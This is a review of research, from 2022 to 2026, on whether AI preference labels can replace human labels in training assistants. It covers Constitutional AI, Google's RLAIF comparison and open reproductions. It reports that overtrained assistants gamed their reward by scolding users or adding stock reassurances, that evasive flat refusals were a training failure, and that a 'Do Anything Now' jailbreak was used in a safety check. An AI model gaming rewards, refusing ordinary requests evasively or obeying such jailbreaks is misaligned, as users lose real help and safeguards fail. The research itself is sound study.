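# Can AI preference labels replace human ones? Tests of Constitutional AI's claim since 2022

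## What Constitutional AI claimed in 2022 and what its experiments compared

Constitutional AI is a method for training language-model assistants in which a model, following a short list of written principles, does part of the judging that paid raters used to do. In *Constitutional AI*, an announcement of 15 December 2022, the AI company Anthropic described a harmless assistant trained "without any human labels identifying harmful outputs". The method is appealing partly because it could save money. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a human preference judgment costs about a dollar or more, and one from a capable model less than a cent. If AI judgments can replace human ones, developers can drop a large part of the human labor in assistant training. The 2022 experiments mostly tested whether Constitutional AI produces a good assistant, rather than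 the narrower question of whether AI judgments can replace human ones.

### Preference labels, reward models and RLHF

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a language model learns to imitate example responses, and use preference labels afterwards. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and either a person or a model can supply it. In April 2022, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which supplied the human side of the later comparison. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies at each turn and picked one.

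A reward model turns such labels into scores. It is a language model with an extra output that gives a single number $r(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model.) The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one response depend only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

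Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing, over all pairs,

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The loss is large when the reward model confidently ranks a pair the wrong way round. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, write the same loss as $\log(1+e^{r_{bad}-r_{good}})$, and Anthropic kept that form.

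In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained, called the policy, then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward responses that score well. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps keep the scores meaningful. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same procedure, but a model provides some or all of the labels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) later showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning can be skipped. Their method, DPO, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs using a Bradley-Terry loss, where a response's reward depends on how much more probable it is under the policy than under the starting model.

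A review with the same title as Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the substitution of AI labels for human ones as replacing the human comparison probability $P_{human}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ with a proxy, $P_{AI}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. The important questions are then how closely the proxy follows human judgment and how its bias affects the policy trained on it.

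### The procedure

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with an assistant that Anthropic had trained by RLHF on helpfulness labels alone. Such a model will help with nearly anything, including things it shouldn't. They gave it "red-team" prompts, which are written to bait a model into harmful behavior, and sampled its answers. They then told the model to critique each answer against a written principle and rewrite it accordingly. In their example, a user asks for help hacking a neighbor's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then writes in its critique that this invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal, and advises against the hacking in its revision.

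Bai and colleagues repeated the cycle of critique and revision four times per prompt, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts, and a model had generated the rest. In the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage, the team then trained a fresh pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary answers from the helpful assistant to keep the new model useful. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions still removed most of the harmful content. In large models, skipping the critiques made little difference to the result.

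For the labeling, the fine-tuned model produced two responses to each red-team prompt. A second model, the AI labeler, received the conversation, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random from another list of 16. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...", and another was to avoid choosing responses that are too preachy. This produced 182,831 AI-labeled comparisons, one per prompt, all about harmlessness.

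Humans still supplied the helpfulness labels. The reward model learned from the AI comparisons mixed with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, and the fine-tuned model then went through reinforcement learning against that hybrid reward. The phrase "without any human labels" therefore applies only to harm. Even the assistant that wrote the critiques and revisions had been trained with RLHF on human helpfulness labels. Bai and colleagues state this openly. They expected that AI feedback could teach helpfulness too, but left the attempt to future work.

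The form of the labels turned out to matter a good deal. A crowdworker's pick entered the data as a plain win or loss. The AI labeler instead gives a probability to "(A)" and to "(B)", and Bai and colleagues used those probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, as the training target. With a soft label $p$ for the first response and a score gap $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$, the loss becomes

$$L = -p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

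which is smallest at $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A 70% label therefore asks for a gap of about 0.85, while a hard label of 100% asks for a gap without limit. Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. The authors' guess at the reason was calibration: Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had found that large models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions tend to match how often they are right.

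Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the labeler writes out its reasoning before answering, makes these probabilities less informative. Once the labeler has picked a winner in its reasoning, it gives that option a probability close to 1, whether the case was easy or hard. A 99% label corresponds to a target score gap of about 4.6, and policies trained on such labels drifted toward extreme responses. Bai and colleagues first clamped the probabilities to between 20% and 80%, which helped slightly. They then settled on 40% to 60%, which helped more. At 60% the target gap is about 0.4. Clamping this tightly removes most of the information about how strongly the labeler preferred a response, leaving mainly which response it preferred.

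### What the experiments found

One test compared the labelers directly, using 438 pairs of responses for which Anthropic researchers had already decided which was better. Of these, 221 came from the 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. Models now scored well over 90% on those, so Bai and colleagues wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. They compared reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels with language models that answered the pairs as multiple-choice questions. The language models' accuracy rose with size, and chain-of-thought reasoning raised it further in the larger ones. From this trend they predicted that models above 52 billion parameters, the largest size they had, would be competitive with the human-trained reward models, which implies that their own best labeler was not quite as accurate.

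The other test compared finished assistants. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with two models at once and chose between their replies at every turn, which produced 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 training snapshots. Bai and colleagues converted the choices into Elo scores, the chess ratings in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. The main baseline was an assistant trained by RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The crowdworkers found the constitutional assistants significantly more harmless than this baseline, and less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. The version with chain-of-thought labels was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version without. Bai and colleagues claimed, based on these results, that AI labels for harmlessness equaled or exceeded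 human ones.

The paper also reported that overtrained assistants scolded users or attached the same reassurance ("you are valid, valued, and cared for") to their answers to most red-team prompts. It calls this Goodharting, meaning that the policy's reward keeps rising after it has stopped tracking quality. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction and spreading the labels over all 16 principles both seemed to help, but the researchers judged the rewording only by reading samples.

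The paper makes a fairly tight comparison between the constitutional assistant before and after reinforcement learning, since both versions share a starting point. The later version is clearly more harmless. The AI labels very likely produced that gain, because the human labels in the mixture concerned only helpfulness. The comparison does not show whether human harmlessness labels would have worked better, worse or equally well.

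### Why the baseline was not a human-label arm

Testing whether AI labels can replace human ones requires a human-label arm, a version of the model trained the same way as the AI-label version but on human labels. The RLHF baseline only partly fits this description. The researchers deliberately used the same reinforcement-learning settings and prompts for both models, but most of what came before that stage differed. The human labelers and the final raters also judged by different standards.

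The most serious difference is probably the standard raters used to judge harmlessness. When Bai and colleagues collected the human harmlessness labels, they asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and pick the *more harmful* of its two replies. Under that rule, a flat "I can't answer that" was about as good as a reply could get, and the labels gave little guidance on what a thoughtful answer to a bad request would look like. Assistants trained on these labels became evasive, as Bai and colleagues had already complained in their April paper. For the final tests in December, they told raters to choose between two equally harmless replies by preferring the one that engaged with the request and explained the objection. The baseline was therefore tested on a different standard from the one it was trained on. The AI labeler's principles were much closer to the new standard, since several of them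 call for a response that answers the person in a thoughtful or friendly way.

The December results give some sign that this mattered. Late in training, the baseline's harmlessness Elo fell, but its responses to 64 red-team prompts kept getting less harmful on a separate 0-to-4 scale, as scored by a model trained on earlier crowdworker ratings. Bai and colleagues suspect that the baseline was growing more evasive and that the raters, following instructions, marked it down. If so, part of the constitutional assistant's lead reflects how it refused rather than how harmless it was, though the data are not enough to determine how much. The accuracy test has a milder form of the same problem. In some of its 217 new pairs, the evasive reply counts as the wrong answer, and the human-trained reward models had probably learned to score evasive replies highly.

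Different workers also supplied the labels and did the final rating. The labels came from workers on the platforms MTurk and Upwork, and the final ratings came from workers at another firm, Surge AI. The older labels were noisy, as Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The constitutional assistants also had a head start, because they began reinforcement learning from a checkpoint already fine-tuned on revised, harmless answers, while the RLHF models began from a plain pretrained model. On harmlessness, that fine-tuned checkpoint already beat the fully trained helpful-only assistant, though not the baseline. The constitutional assistant's win at the end of training therefore doesn't show how much of the win came from the labels and how much from the revisions.

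The labeled pairs also differed. The AI labeler judged pairs written by the policy's own starting checkpoint, while the human labels covered pairs from older models. The December paper suggests that using the checkpoint's pairs would help, because the reward model then trains on the kind of text it will later have to score. If the December baseline relied on the April collection of human labels, it also had far fewer judgments about harm to learn from. That collection held about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, roughly a quarter of the AI-labeled number.

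None of this counts against Constitutional AI as a method, since it produced the assistant its developers wanted, one that was harmless without being evasive. But the experiments compared two complete training procedures, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) correctly notes that Bai and colleagues did not directly compare human and AI feedback.

In a clean test, people and the AI labeler would judge the same response pairs, drawn from the same prompts, under the same written criterion. Each set of labels would train a reward model, with the same architecture, settings and number of labels, and any human helpfulness data would go into both or neither. Both policies would start from the same SFT checkpoint, train on the same prompts and stop at comparable points, because overtraining changes a policy's behavior. The same raters would judge both policies blind, under instructions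 that match the labeling criterion. The experimenter would still have to decide whether to use soft labels. A single human pick is a 0 or a 1, whereas a model can supply a probability without extra labeling, and Bai and colleagues found that these probabilities helped a great deal. If AI labels win with soft labels against hard human ones, the reason may be the format of the labels rather than the judgment behind them.

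## Google's controlled comparison of AI and human labels, 2023-2024

Within a year, researchers at Google ran the comparison that Anthropic's experiments lacked. In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had a language model compare pairs of responses that people had already compared, then trained one policy on each set of labels. The version they posted in September 2023 covered only summarization. The 2024 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML and retitled *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, added helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue, a test with an AI labeler no bigger than the policy, and a method that needs no reward model.

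### Two arms that differ mainly in their labels

The summarization task uses Reddit posts and about 92,000 pairs of summaries. The human judgments on those pairs come from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The dialogue pairs come from Anthropic's April 2022 data, with over 40,000 training pairs each for helpfulness and harmlessness. The human-label arm trains on the original human judgments. The AI-label arm trains on new judgments of every pair by PaLM 2 Large, one of Google's language models.

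Almost everything after that is the same in both arms. The policy and the reward model are versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest model in the experiments. Both policies start from the same SFT checkpoint and train on the same prompts with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. There is no self-revision step that would give one arm an advantage, and the AI-label arm includes no human helpfulness data. For harmlessness, Lee and colleagues told the AI labeler to choose "the most harmful response", nearly the same instruction Anthropic had given its crowdworkers.

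A few differences between the two arms remain. The AI labels were probabilities, while the human labels were 0 or 1, and the team did not report a run with the AI labels rounded. In summarization, the two reward models also started from different checkpoints, because each was about one percentage point more accurate when trained from its own. An AI judge was also used in both arms. To decide when to stop training, the team shortlisted four high-reward checkpoints per policy, had an off-the-shelf language model compare their responses with the SFT model's, and read a dozen examples themselves. This may have shifted the human-label policy toward responses that a language model rates highly. The effect was probably small, but the team did not measure it.

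Human judges then ranked the policies' responses to held-out prompts, with no ties allowed. For harmlessness, they marked each response as harmless or harmful, because many responses were equally safe and hard to rank. Three people rated the responses to each of about 2,000 prompts. If those prompts were split evenly over the three tasks, each win rate has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points, so a result of 50% shows that the policies are close but not that they are equal.

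### From token probabilities to a label

The AI labeler reads an instruction, the prompt, two responses marked 1 and 2, and a closing line such as "Preferred Summary=". Lee and colleagues form a soft label much as Bai and colleagues did, from the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ that the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next token:

$$P(1) = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}$$

Language models often favor a response because of its position in the prompt, which is called position bias. To offset this bias, the team queries the labeler twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and averages the results.

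Here is an example with invented numbers. When summary A comes first, the labeler gives "1" a log-probability of −0.4 and "2" one of −1.8, so A gets 80%. When the order is reversed, A is number 2, and the log-probabilities are −0.9 for "1" and −0.7 for "2", so A gets only 55%. The average is about 68% for A and 32% for B, and the reward model trains on that soft label. A labeler that gave 90% to whichever summary came first would give A 90% and then 10%, which averages to 50% and carries no information about which summary is better.

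The labeler can also write a rationale before it answers. The team appends this to the prompt and reads off the two probabilities as before. Like Bai and colleagues' clamping, averaging over both orders moderates some extreme probabilities, because a labeler that strongly favors a different summary in each order ends up near 50%.

### Win rates and harmless rates

Models trained on AI labels and models trained on human labels performed equally well on summarization and helpfulness. Raters tend to prefer longer responses, so Lee and colleagues also estimated what each win rate would be if the two responses were the same length.

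| Comparison | Summarization | At equal length | Helpful dialogue | At equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels over SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels over SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels over human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

None of the differences between the two arms is statistically significant. For summarization, the length correction removes more than half of both policies' lead over the SFT model. Their summaries averaged 164 characters (AI labels) and 161 (human labels), against 132 for the SFT model. Since both arms lengthened their summaries by about the same amount, the correction hardly changes the comparison between them. The correction uses a simple regression of preference on relative length, which the team calls imperfect.

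The AI-label policy clearly did better on harmlessness. Judges marked 88% of its responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label policy and 64% for SFT, and correcting for length widens the gap slightly. The team had claimed "comparable or superior" performance in an earlier abstract, but claimed only "comparable" performance in the ICML abstract.

Noise in the human labels may explain the AI labels' higher harmless rate. Anthropic's researchers had often disagreed with their crowdworkers, and Bai and colleagues had selected workers for the quality of their conversations rather than of their labels. A model that applies one instruction consistently could plausibly label better than those workers did. But a flat refusal counts as harmless, so the harmless rate does not penalize evasion. Lee and colleagues do not report how evasive or useful these policies were, so their result does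 not show whether AI labels avoid the evasiveness that troubled Anthropic.

### How often the labeler agrees with people

With the best prompt for each task, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human label on 78.0% of summarization pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues chose those prompts by testing variants on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labeled examples per task, so the AI-label arm used some human labels, but only to choose prompts. The chosen prompts raised agreement by one to three percentage points over the plainest prompt. Prompting the model to reason helped on summarization, and including worked examples helped only on harmlessness. Including eight examples cut agreement on summaries to 69.8%.

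Sampling 16 rationales and averaging their verdicts also lowered agreement with human labels, to 72.8% at the highest sampling temperature. Bai and colleagues had found a small gain from averaging five. The Google team suspected that its randomly sampled rationales were worse than the single most likely one.

Lee and colleagues compare the AI labeler's 78% agreement with human labels on summaries to a rate of 73-77% between humans, and conclude that the labeler does well. The comparison favors the labeler, because they kept only pairs on which the human labeler had been highly confident, while the human figures come from ordinary pairs. On those, Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and hired labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. A fairer benchmark may be about 80%, the rate at which Stiennon and colleagues expected their labelers'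 high-confidence choices to match their own. This benchmark is rough, because they set the confidence threshold separately for each labeler, while Lee and colleagues used one cutoff for everyone. It suggests that PaLM 2 Large was close to human agreement on these pairs, and perhaps slightly below it.

Smaller labelers did worse and were more swayed by position:

| AI labeler | Agreement on summaries | Chose the same position in both orders | Usual choice in those cases |
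|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% | First (94%) |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% | Second (99%) |

Newer models have the same weakness to very different degrees. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first position's share of wins is from one half in 21 judge models. The gap ranges from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and small, cheap models generally do worst. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 judged summaries in both orders and chose the second position both times in 794 cases and the first position both times in one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38. It is therefore still worth querying in both orders, particularly with a small labeler.

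### Why a weak labeler still trained a good policy

PaLM 2 Extra-Small agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Yet when Lee and colleagues trained a summarization policy on its labels, judges preferred that policy's summaries to those of the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model 68% of the time. The rate was 71% for the policy trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels, a difference that is not statistically significant. For summaries of equal length, both rates were 59%.

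Part of the answer is that random errors do little harm when there are many labels. Suppose people prefer the first response with probability $p$, and the labeler reverses their verdict at random with probability $\epsilon$. It then prefers the first response with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\epsilon)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

which lies on the same side of one half as $p$ whenever $\epsilon$ is below one half. With $\epsilon = 0.373$, the preference is only a quarter as strong but still points the right way, and a reward model can recover it from tens of thousands of pairs. The reward model trained on Extra-Small's labels in fact agreed with held-out human labels 66.4% of the time, slightly more often than the labeler itself had on its own test pairs.

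The soft labels probably help too. On the 56% of pairs where Extra-Small chose a response by its position, averaging pulls the label toward 50%, so those pairs should have little effect on the reward model. If agreement on them was no better than chance, the labeler must have agreed with people on about 79% of the remaining pairs to reach 62.7% overall. This is a rough estimate, but it would mean that the labels with the most influence on training match human ones much more often than the overall rate suggests. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when two responses are close in quality. Mistakes on such pairs should also do the least harm.

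In the team's own sensitivity test, however, a gain of two points in agreement made a visible difference. They trained two summarization policies on labels from PaLM 2 Large, one using a plain prompt with 76.1% agreement and the other a detailed prompt with reasoning and 78.0% agreement. Judges preferred the second policy 59% of the time, or 55% at equal length. In the other experiment, a loss of fifteen points made hardly any difference. The reward models' accuracy doesn't resolve this discrepancy, because the one behind the worse policy matched held-out human labels more often (77.9% against 74.2%).

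With only two policies, the test cannot establish much, as the team acknowledges. The results also vary between evaluations. With the detailed prompt, the AI-label policy beat SFT 71% of the time in the main experiment but 67% in the sensitivity test. Labeler agreement seems to help identify a bad labeler, but it seems unreliable for predicting which of two decent ones will train the better policy. The 68% figure is the Extra-Small-labeled policy's win rate over SFT. The team did not report a head-to-head comparison between that policy and the human-label policy, so the result shows that a weak labeler can improve a model, but not that it can replace people.

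### Scoring responses directly

In the variant the team calls direct-RLAIF, a language model scores each response during reinforcement learning, with no preference labels and no reward model. The prompt asks for a rating $i$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$, from 1 to 10. Lee and colleagues compute the probability of each rating and take the average:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x,y)$$

They then rescale the score to lie between −1 and 1. For example, invented probabilities of 20% for a 6, 50% for a 7 and 30% for an 8 give a score of 7.1, which rescales linearly to about 0.36. The average keeps distinctions that a single whole-number rating would lose.

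With Extra-Small as the scorer, direct-RLAIF beat SFT on summarization 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy whose reward model was trained on Extra-Small's labels. Judges preferred the direct-RLAIF policy to the other 60% of the time (56% at equal length). The team also reports, in slides for the ICML talk, a 66% win rate over SFT on helpfulness, against 63% for ordinary RLAIF. They suggest that direct scoring does better because a reward model loses some of the labeler's information. Another possible reason is that a reward model is trained on a fixed set of old responses and may become less accurate as the policy's writing changes, whereas the labeler scores each new response directly.

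Direct scoring with a large model takes a lot of compute, because the model has to read every response the policy writes in training. It also has no human counterpart, since nobody could pay people to score all those responses. Its success is therefore better evidence of what AI feedback can do than of whether AI labels match human ones. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers have since expanded AI feedback from preference labels to rewards based on written rubrics.

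### Costs and limits

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, labeling a pair of summaries in both orders, with reasoning, cost about $0.06. They estimated $0.67 for a human label, based on Google Cloud's annotation prices and an average of 304 words to read. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labeler. Both prices are now old, and the figures from Lambert's book imply that human labels cost more than a hundred times as much as AI labels.

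Adding AI labels to human ones brought no benefit in this study. A summarization policy trained with both beat SFT 71% of the time, against 74% for human labels alone, and judges had no significant preference between the two. The team had pooled two sets of labels for the same pairs, and suggested other ways of combining them that later researchers took up. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label meaningfully improved on SFT once the team had corrected for length, so that dataset can't be used to compare them. The main results, by contrast, come from data on which RLHF was already known to work.

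Policies with equal win rates can also have different faults. The team read the summaries and noticed that the human-label policy sometimes invented details, such as an age that wasn't in the post, when the AI-label policy did not. The AI-label policy sometimes wrote less fluent summaries, with run-on sentences. The team did not count how often either fault occurred.

The labeler in the main test was also much larger than the policy. Some of the gain may therefore come from a weak model learning from a strong one, which would not help a developer whose best model is the one being trained. The Extra-Small experiment reduces this concern for summarization. But its labeler had gone through general instruction training that the policy had not, and the response pairs came from OpenAI's older models, so the team declined to call it self-improvement.

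For Constitutional AI, the study supports the narrower claim that AI labels can replace human labels of harm, this time with a proper comparison to training on human labels. It also extends the claim to helpfulness, which Bai and colleagues had left to future work. But it does not test the other two parts of their method, because the labeler followed a short task instruction instead of a constitution and no model revised its own answers. Lee and colleagues also trained separate policies for helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas Anthropic had struggled to get both from a single assistant.

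## Reproductions with open models, and whether the preference step caused the gains, 2024-2026

Open reproductions run some version of Bai and colleagues' procedure, including the self-revision that Google's study left out, on models that anyone can download. Unlike Google's study, none of them trains a second model on human labels, so they can show whether the method works outside Anthropic but not whether AI labels are as good as human ones. Some also report scores before and after the preference step, which raises the question of how much of the improvement came from preference labels.

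### Hugging Face's recipe

Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (February 2024) starts with Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model that follows instructions well and has few guardrails. The team gave it red-team prompts from Anthropic's public dataset and had it critique and revise its answers using Anthropic's own principles. With the principles alone, revisions could open with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", so the team added worked examples to the prompt. Even then, the model sometimes failed to identify the harm in its own answer.

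The team split about 42,600 examples into two halves. They used the revisions from one half for SFT, training the Mistral 7B base model on them along with ordinary helpful conversations. They used the other half as preference pairs for DPO, with each revision marked "chosen" and the original answer "rejected".

In each constitutional pair, the revised answer is automatically labeled as the preferred one, with no AI judge comparing it to the original, so the label is wrong whenever the revision failed to improve the answer. The model card, Hugging Face's *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI*, also lists UltraFeedback, a general set of answer pairs ranked by GPT-4, among the DPO data, so some of the training did use AI judgments. Because the recipe has no comparison arm trained on human labels, it tests whether the method can be reproduced but not whether AI labels can replace human ones.

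The team measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. Adding 15% of the constitutional data to the SFT mix raised the score from about 6.25 to about 6.38, and adding more raised it further. (According to the post, that 15% was about 32,000 examples, but the whole SFT half has only 21,300, so the exact amount is unclear.) Hugging Face suggests that the score rose because Mistral Instruct is a strong model and the base model picked up some of its helpfulness by imitating its revisions.

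The safety check used ten held-out prompts, with and without a "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, which tells the model to ignore its restrictions. The team also trained a variant whose principles asked for sarcastic refusals. The table shows the number of prompts on which each model avoided undesirable content.

| Model | Plain prompt | With jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, SFT and DPO | 5/10 | 1/10 |
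| Constitutional, SFT only | 10/10 | 5/10 |
| Constitutional, SFT and DPO | 10/10 | 5/10 |
| Sarcastic variant, SFT only | 9/10 | 7/10 |
| Sarcastic variant, SFT and DPO | 10/10 | 9/10 |

With so few prompts, the gap between 5 and 1 under the jailbreak could be due to chance. The gap between 10 and 5 is harder to dismiss, although the test and training prompts came from the same dataset.

On plain prompts, SFT alone scored the same as SFT plus DPO because SFT had left nothing to improve. Under the jailbreak there was room for improvement, but DPO added nothing in the main version and gained two prompts in the sarcastic one. The DPO runs may have gone on too long. The team found the sarcastic DPO model over-trained and recommended the SFT version instead. The main model might also have done better with a shorter run, since its model card shows the loss on held-out pairs rising from 0.50 after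 the first pass through the data to 0.63 after the third, while the training loss fell to about 0.03.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAlign*, followed the original procedure more closely by including an AI labeler. They sampled two answers per prompt from the SFT model and asked the same model which was safer, once in each order, discarding ties. On SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, Mistral v0.1 went from 54% safe to 75% after SFT and 86% after DPO. Mistral v0.2 went from 81% to 91% and then 92%. The preference step accounted for about a third of the gain for the weaker model and very little for the stronger one, which was already near the top of the scale before DPO.

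The 11-point gain for Mistral v0.1 is some of the better evidence that AI preference labels can reduce harm in an open model, because no stronger model wrote or judged the answers. But Lu and colleagues did not report a run that put the same effort into more SFT, so part of the gain could come from extra training on similar prompts.

### Labels from a strong model, or answers from it

In the same month as the Hugging Face recipe, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) at Stanford and Toyota Research Institute found a similar tie on helpfulness in a much larger experiment. Their paper, *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, distinguishes three roles for a strong language model. A teacher writes the example answers for SFT, a critic labels which of two answers is better, and an evaluator judges the finished policy. Developers of open models often used GPT-3.5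 as the teacher and the stronger GPT-4 as the critic. These models improved after the preference step, but that was also the first step that used GPT-4.

To separate the two effects, Sharma and colleagues trained a range of open base models on single-turn instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The RLAIF pipeline used 10% of the prompts for SFT and the other 90% for DPO on the critic's labels, while the SFT-only runs used all the prompts. The smaller share of SFT data hurts RLAIF little, because SFT improves a model quickly at first and then levels off. Llama 7B was barely better after SFT on all the prompts than after SFT on a tenth of them.

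Two other choices favored RLAIF. Each preference pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the SFT model, because this produced better policies than pairing two answers from the SFT model. The same model, with the same prompt, served as both critic and evaluator, so the RLAIF policies were trained on the preferences of the model that later judged them. The evaluation was AlpacaEval, in which the evaluator compares a policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

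Sharma and colleagues found that with GPT-3.5 as teacher, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude raised win rates substantially, often by more than ten percentage points, except for Llama 7B with GPT-4 feedback. They then dropped the feedback and ran SFT on answers written by the critic. These SFT models matched or beat the RLAIF models for every base model tested, whether the critic was GPT-4 or Claude. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, the preference step added little or nothing. Much of the gain that developers had credited to AI feedback therefore came from using a critic stronger than the teacher.

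Their explanation uses a toy problem with 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. SFT copies the teacher. RLAIF compares the student's own answers and then reweights them:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_s(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_s(a)$ is the student's starting probability for answer $a$, $r(a)$ is the learned reward, and $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how far the policy may move. As an invented example, suppose the student gives a mediocre answer 40% of the time and an excellent one 0.1% of the time, with rewards of 0.5 and 0.9. Reweighting raises the probability of the excellent answer relative to the mediocre one by a factor of about 55, but the mediocre answer is still about seven times as common. A student that rarely produces good answers therefore gains more from copying a teacher that often does than from reweighting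 its own answers.

This fits the first result better than the second. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, half the answers in the preference pairs were GPT-4's own, so there were good answers to reinforce, but DPO still did little. Sharma and colleagues suspect that some base models also respond poorly to preference training. When they swapped the preference data of two models in one test, the base model mattered much more than the source of the pairs. Llama 7B had a win rate of 45% when trained on pairs with its own answers and 48% on pairs with Mistral 7B's, while Mistral had 71% on its own and 69% on Llama's.

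The study compares a strong model's labels with its answers. It contains no human labels, so it can't show whether the model's labels are worse than a person's. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending the result to human feedback, where earlier work had repeatedly found that RLHF improves on SFT. They suggest that people asked to write thousands of answers often write worse ones than they would prefer to read, and that people find it easier to compare two answers than to write one. With a language model, a label can be more expensive than an answer, because the model has to read two full answers to produce it. A developer with access to GPT-4 might therefore do better to collect its answers than its labels.

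Learning from a stronger model is an effective way to build a good assistant, but it is a problem mainly for the idea that a model can supervise itself.

### Preference training without a strong model

Lee and colleagues' same-size labeler had already suggested that preference labels can help without a stronger model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues removed strong models from the preference data altogether. They started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open assistant that averages 57.2 on eleven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. For each prompt, they paired an answer from Qwen 2.5 3B, which averages about the same, with one from the 1.5B version, which averages 45.8, and always marked the larger model's answer as preferred. DPO on these pairs raised Tülu's average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 using the original Tülu 3 preference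 data, which has answers from much larger models and scores from GPT-4o.

Imitation is unlikely to explain this. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs of answers from weaker models. SFT on the better answer in each pair lowered Llama's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the full pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. A preference pair shows which of two answers is better, and training on that difference can apparently improve a model beyond the quality of either answer.

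The two studies' results probably differ because their starting models had different amounts of training. Sharma and colleagues began with base models that had only a little SFT. Geng and colleagues began with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had already trained on many strong answers and so may have had less to gain from imitation. The tests also differ, since AlpacaEval measures which answer a judge prefers, while most of Geng and colleagues' benchmarks have right answers.

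Geng and colleagues, however, show the value of preference training rather than of AI labels, since their main recipe uses no AI labeler. When they had GPT-4o relabel the pairs, it agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and the resulting policy scored 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the rule, which suggests that the AI judge was replaceable too. Hugging Face's pairs of revisions and originals also rely on an assumed difference in quality instead of a judgment.

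Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that that shortcut gave worse results. They took preference data built from many models' answers and ranked by an AI judge, then replaced all the answers with new ones from one larger and one smaller model. Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score across four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by an average of 0.1.

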